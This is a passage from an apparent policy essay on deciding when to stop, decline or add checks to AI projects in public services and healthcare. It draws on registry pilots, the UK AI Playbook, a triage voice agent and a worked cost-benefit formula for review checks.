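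The accuracy percentage also depends on whether it counts fields or whole records. If a record has 20 fields and the AI gets each one right 80% of the time, with independent errors, only about 1% of records will be completely correct. A stopping rule of "at least 90% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the 90% refers to and how accurate the staff are.

The British Columbia registry, whose lessons appear in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, had more success with an AI tool it built itself. According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, the registry trained the model on two years of data that human registrars had already validated, and it analysed the model's errors. It then ran a pilot from September to November 2022. The two registries may have given AI different tasks, but British Columbia's result is a reason not to conclude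 from Nebraska's that AI can't do registry work. A newer model might also get past 80%.

Sometimes a buyer can stop even earlier, before anyone uses the tool. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, Will Landry, chief information officer of FMOL Health in Louisiana, describes a billing tool meant to make coding easier. Setup was far more complex than the vendor had suggested, and FMOL ended the contract before the tool was used. A stopping rule is much less useful if the contract doesn't let the buyer leave.

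### Is "do not use AI" a real option?

Official guidance increasingly tells public bodies to consider not using AI. The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, warns civil servants that AI will sometimes be the wrong choice and that an older technology may solve their problem more easily. It recommends focusing on problems that only AI can solve, or where AI has significant advantages over existing methods. It also advises against some uses, including fully automated decisions about someone's health or safety. A copy of the principles archived in July 2026 is slightly firmer, telling staff to "always consider" whether a simpler technology would do.

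On paper, then, officials can decide against using AI, but they may not feel free to do so. When the Playbook came out, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described it as a "call to arms" to use AI "at whiplash speed", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government issues AI playbook to repair ‘broken public services’*. An official who recommends a better web form instead may reasonably worry about how that will be received.

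Declining to build or buy becomes a real option when somebody has the authority to refuse. The Playbook recommends a governance board that reviews and authorizes uses of AI, and a department could let that board reject a proposal at the start. The IT director who rejected a vendor's product in the study by Johnson and colleagues had that authority, but reviewers in some other cities did not.

Guidance can also be too cautious. The Playbook states that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which is badly out of date. A department that took this literally would keep giving people work that current models do well. Advice about what AI can't do needs an expiry date because it becomes outdated sooner than advice about who should be accountable.

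Some guidance allows for changing the problem as well as rejecting it. California's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI, 2025) advises departments to do an early "gut check" on their data, which might lead them to change the problem statement. Changing it could save a team from attempting something impossible, but could also lead the team to do what CarCorp did and keep changing the problem to suit the data until it no longer matches the goal. A department that changes its problem statement should treat the new version as a new proposal and ask again whether a flawless system would achieve what the department wants.

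### What caution costs

Checks take time, which delays the benefits of a useful system. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandoning a system can prevent harm or lose benefits. They cite research in which members of the public wanted to avoid unnecessary technology but also worried about what they would lose if nobody built certain tools.

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute would extend an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. A hospital that rejected such a tool out of general caution could keep its nurses busy with calls that don't need them. But the share of calls doesn't show whether patients with dangerous symptoms reached a nurse quickly, so a hospital should also check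 a sample of calls for this before copying Duke.

An organization can estimate roughly whether another check is worth the delay. Let p be the chance that the project is misframed, q the chance that the check would catch this, and L the loss it would prevent. The check costs k and delays the project by a time d, during which a sound project would have produced benefits worth b per month. The check is worthwhile when

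p × q × L > k + (1 − p) × d × b

Suppose a council's project has a 20% chance of a framing error, and a check that takes one month and costs £10,000 would catch half of such errors. If a sound project is worth £20,000 a month, the check's expected cost is £26,000 (£10,000 for the check itself, plus an 80% chance of losing £20,000 to the delay). If a framing error would cost £500,000, the check would save £50,000 on average and is worth doing. If the council could switch the system off after losing £100,000, the check would save only £10,000 on average, and the council would do better to start without it. This leaves out the chance that a check wrongly stops a good project, which would make checking less attractive.

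The loss should include harm to other people as well as the organization's own costs. A wrongful welfare investigation can be traumatic, so Amsterdam had good reason to test for a long time. Sorting letters is easier to reverse. In the parallel run, the AI found 20 more urgent letters than the clerks in four weeks. At that rate, the clerks would fail to notice about 65 more urgent letters in time during another three months of meetings.

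Instead of holding more meetings or replacing the clerks, the council could let the AI add letters to the clerks' urgent pile but never remove any. If the clerks kept reading as carefully as before, they and the AI would together find 180 urgent letters every four weeks, compared with 150 for the clerks alone. But 120 of the 300 letters in the pile would be false alarms, and the repairs team would have to say whether it could cope with them.
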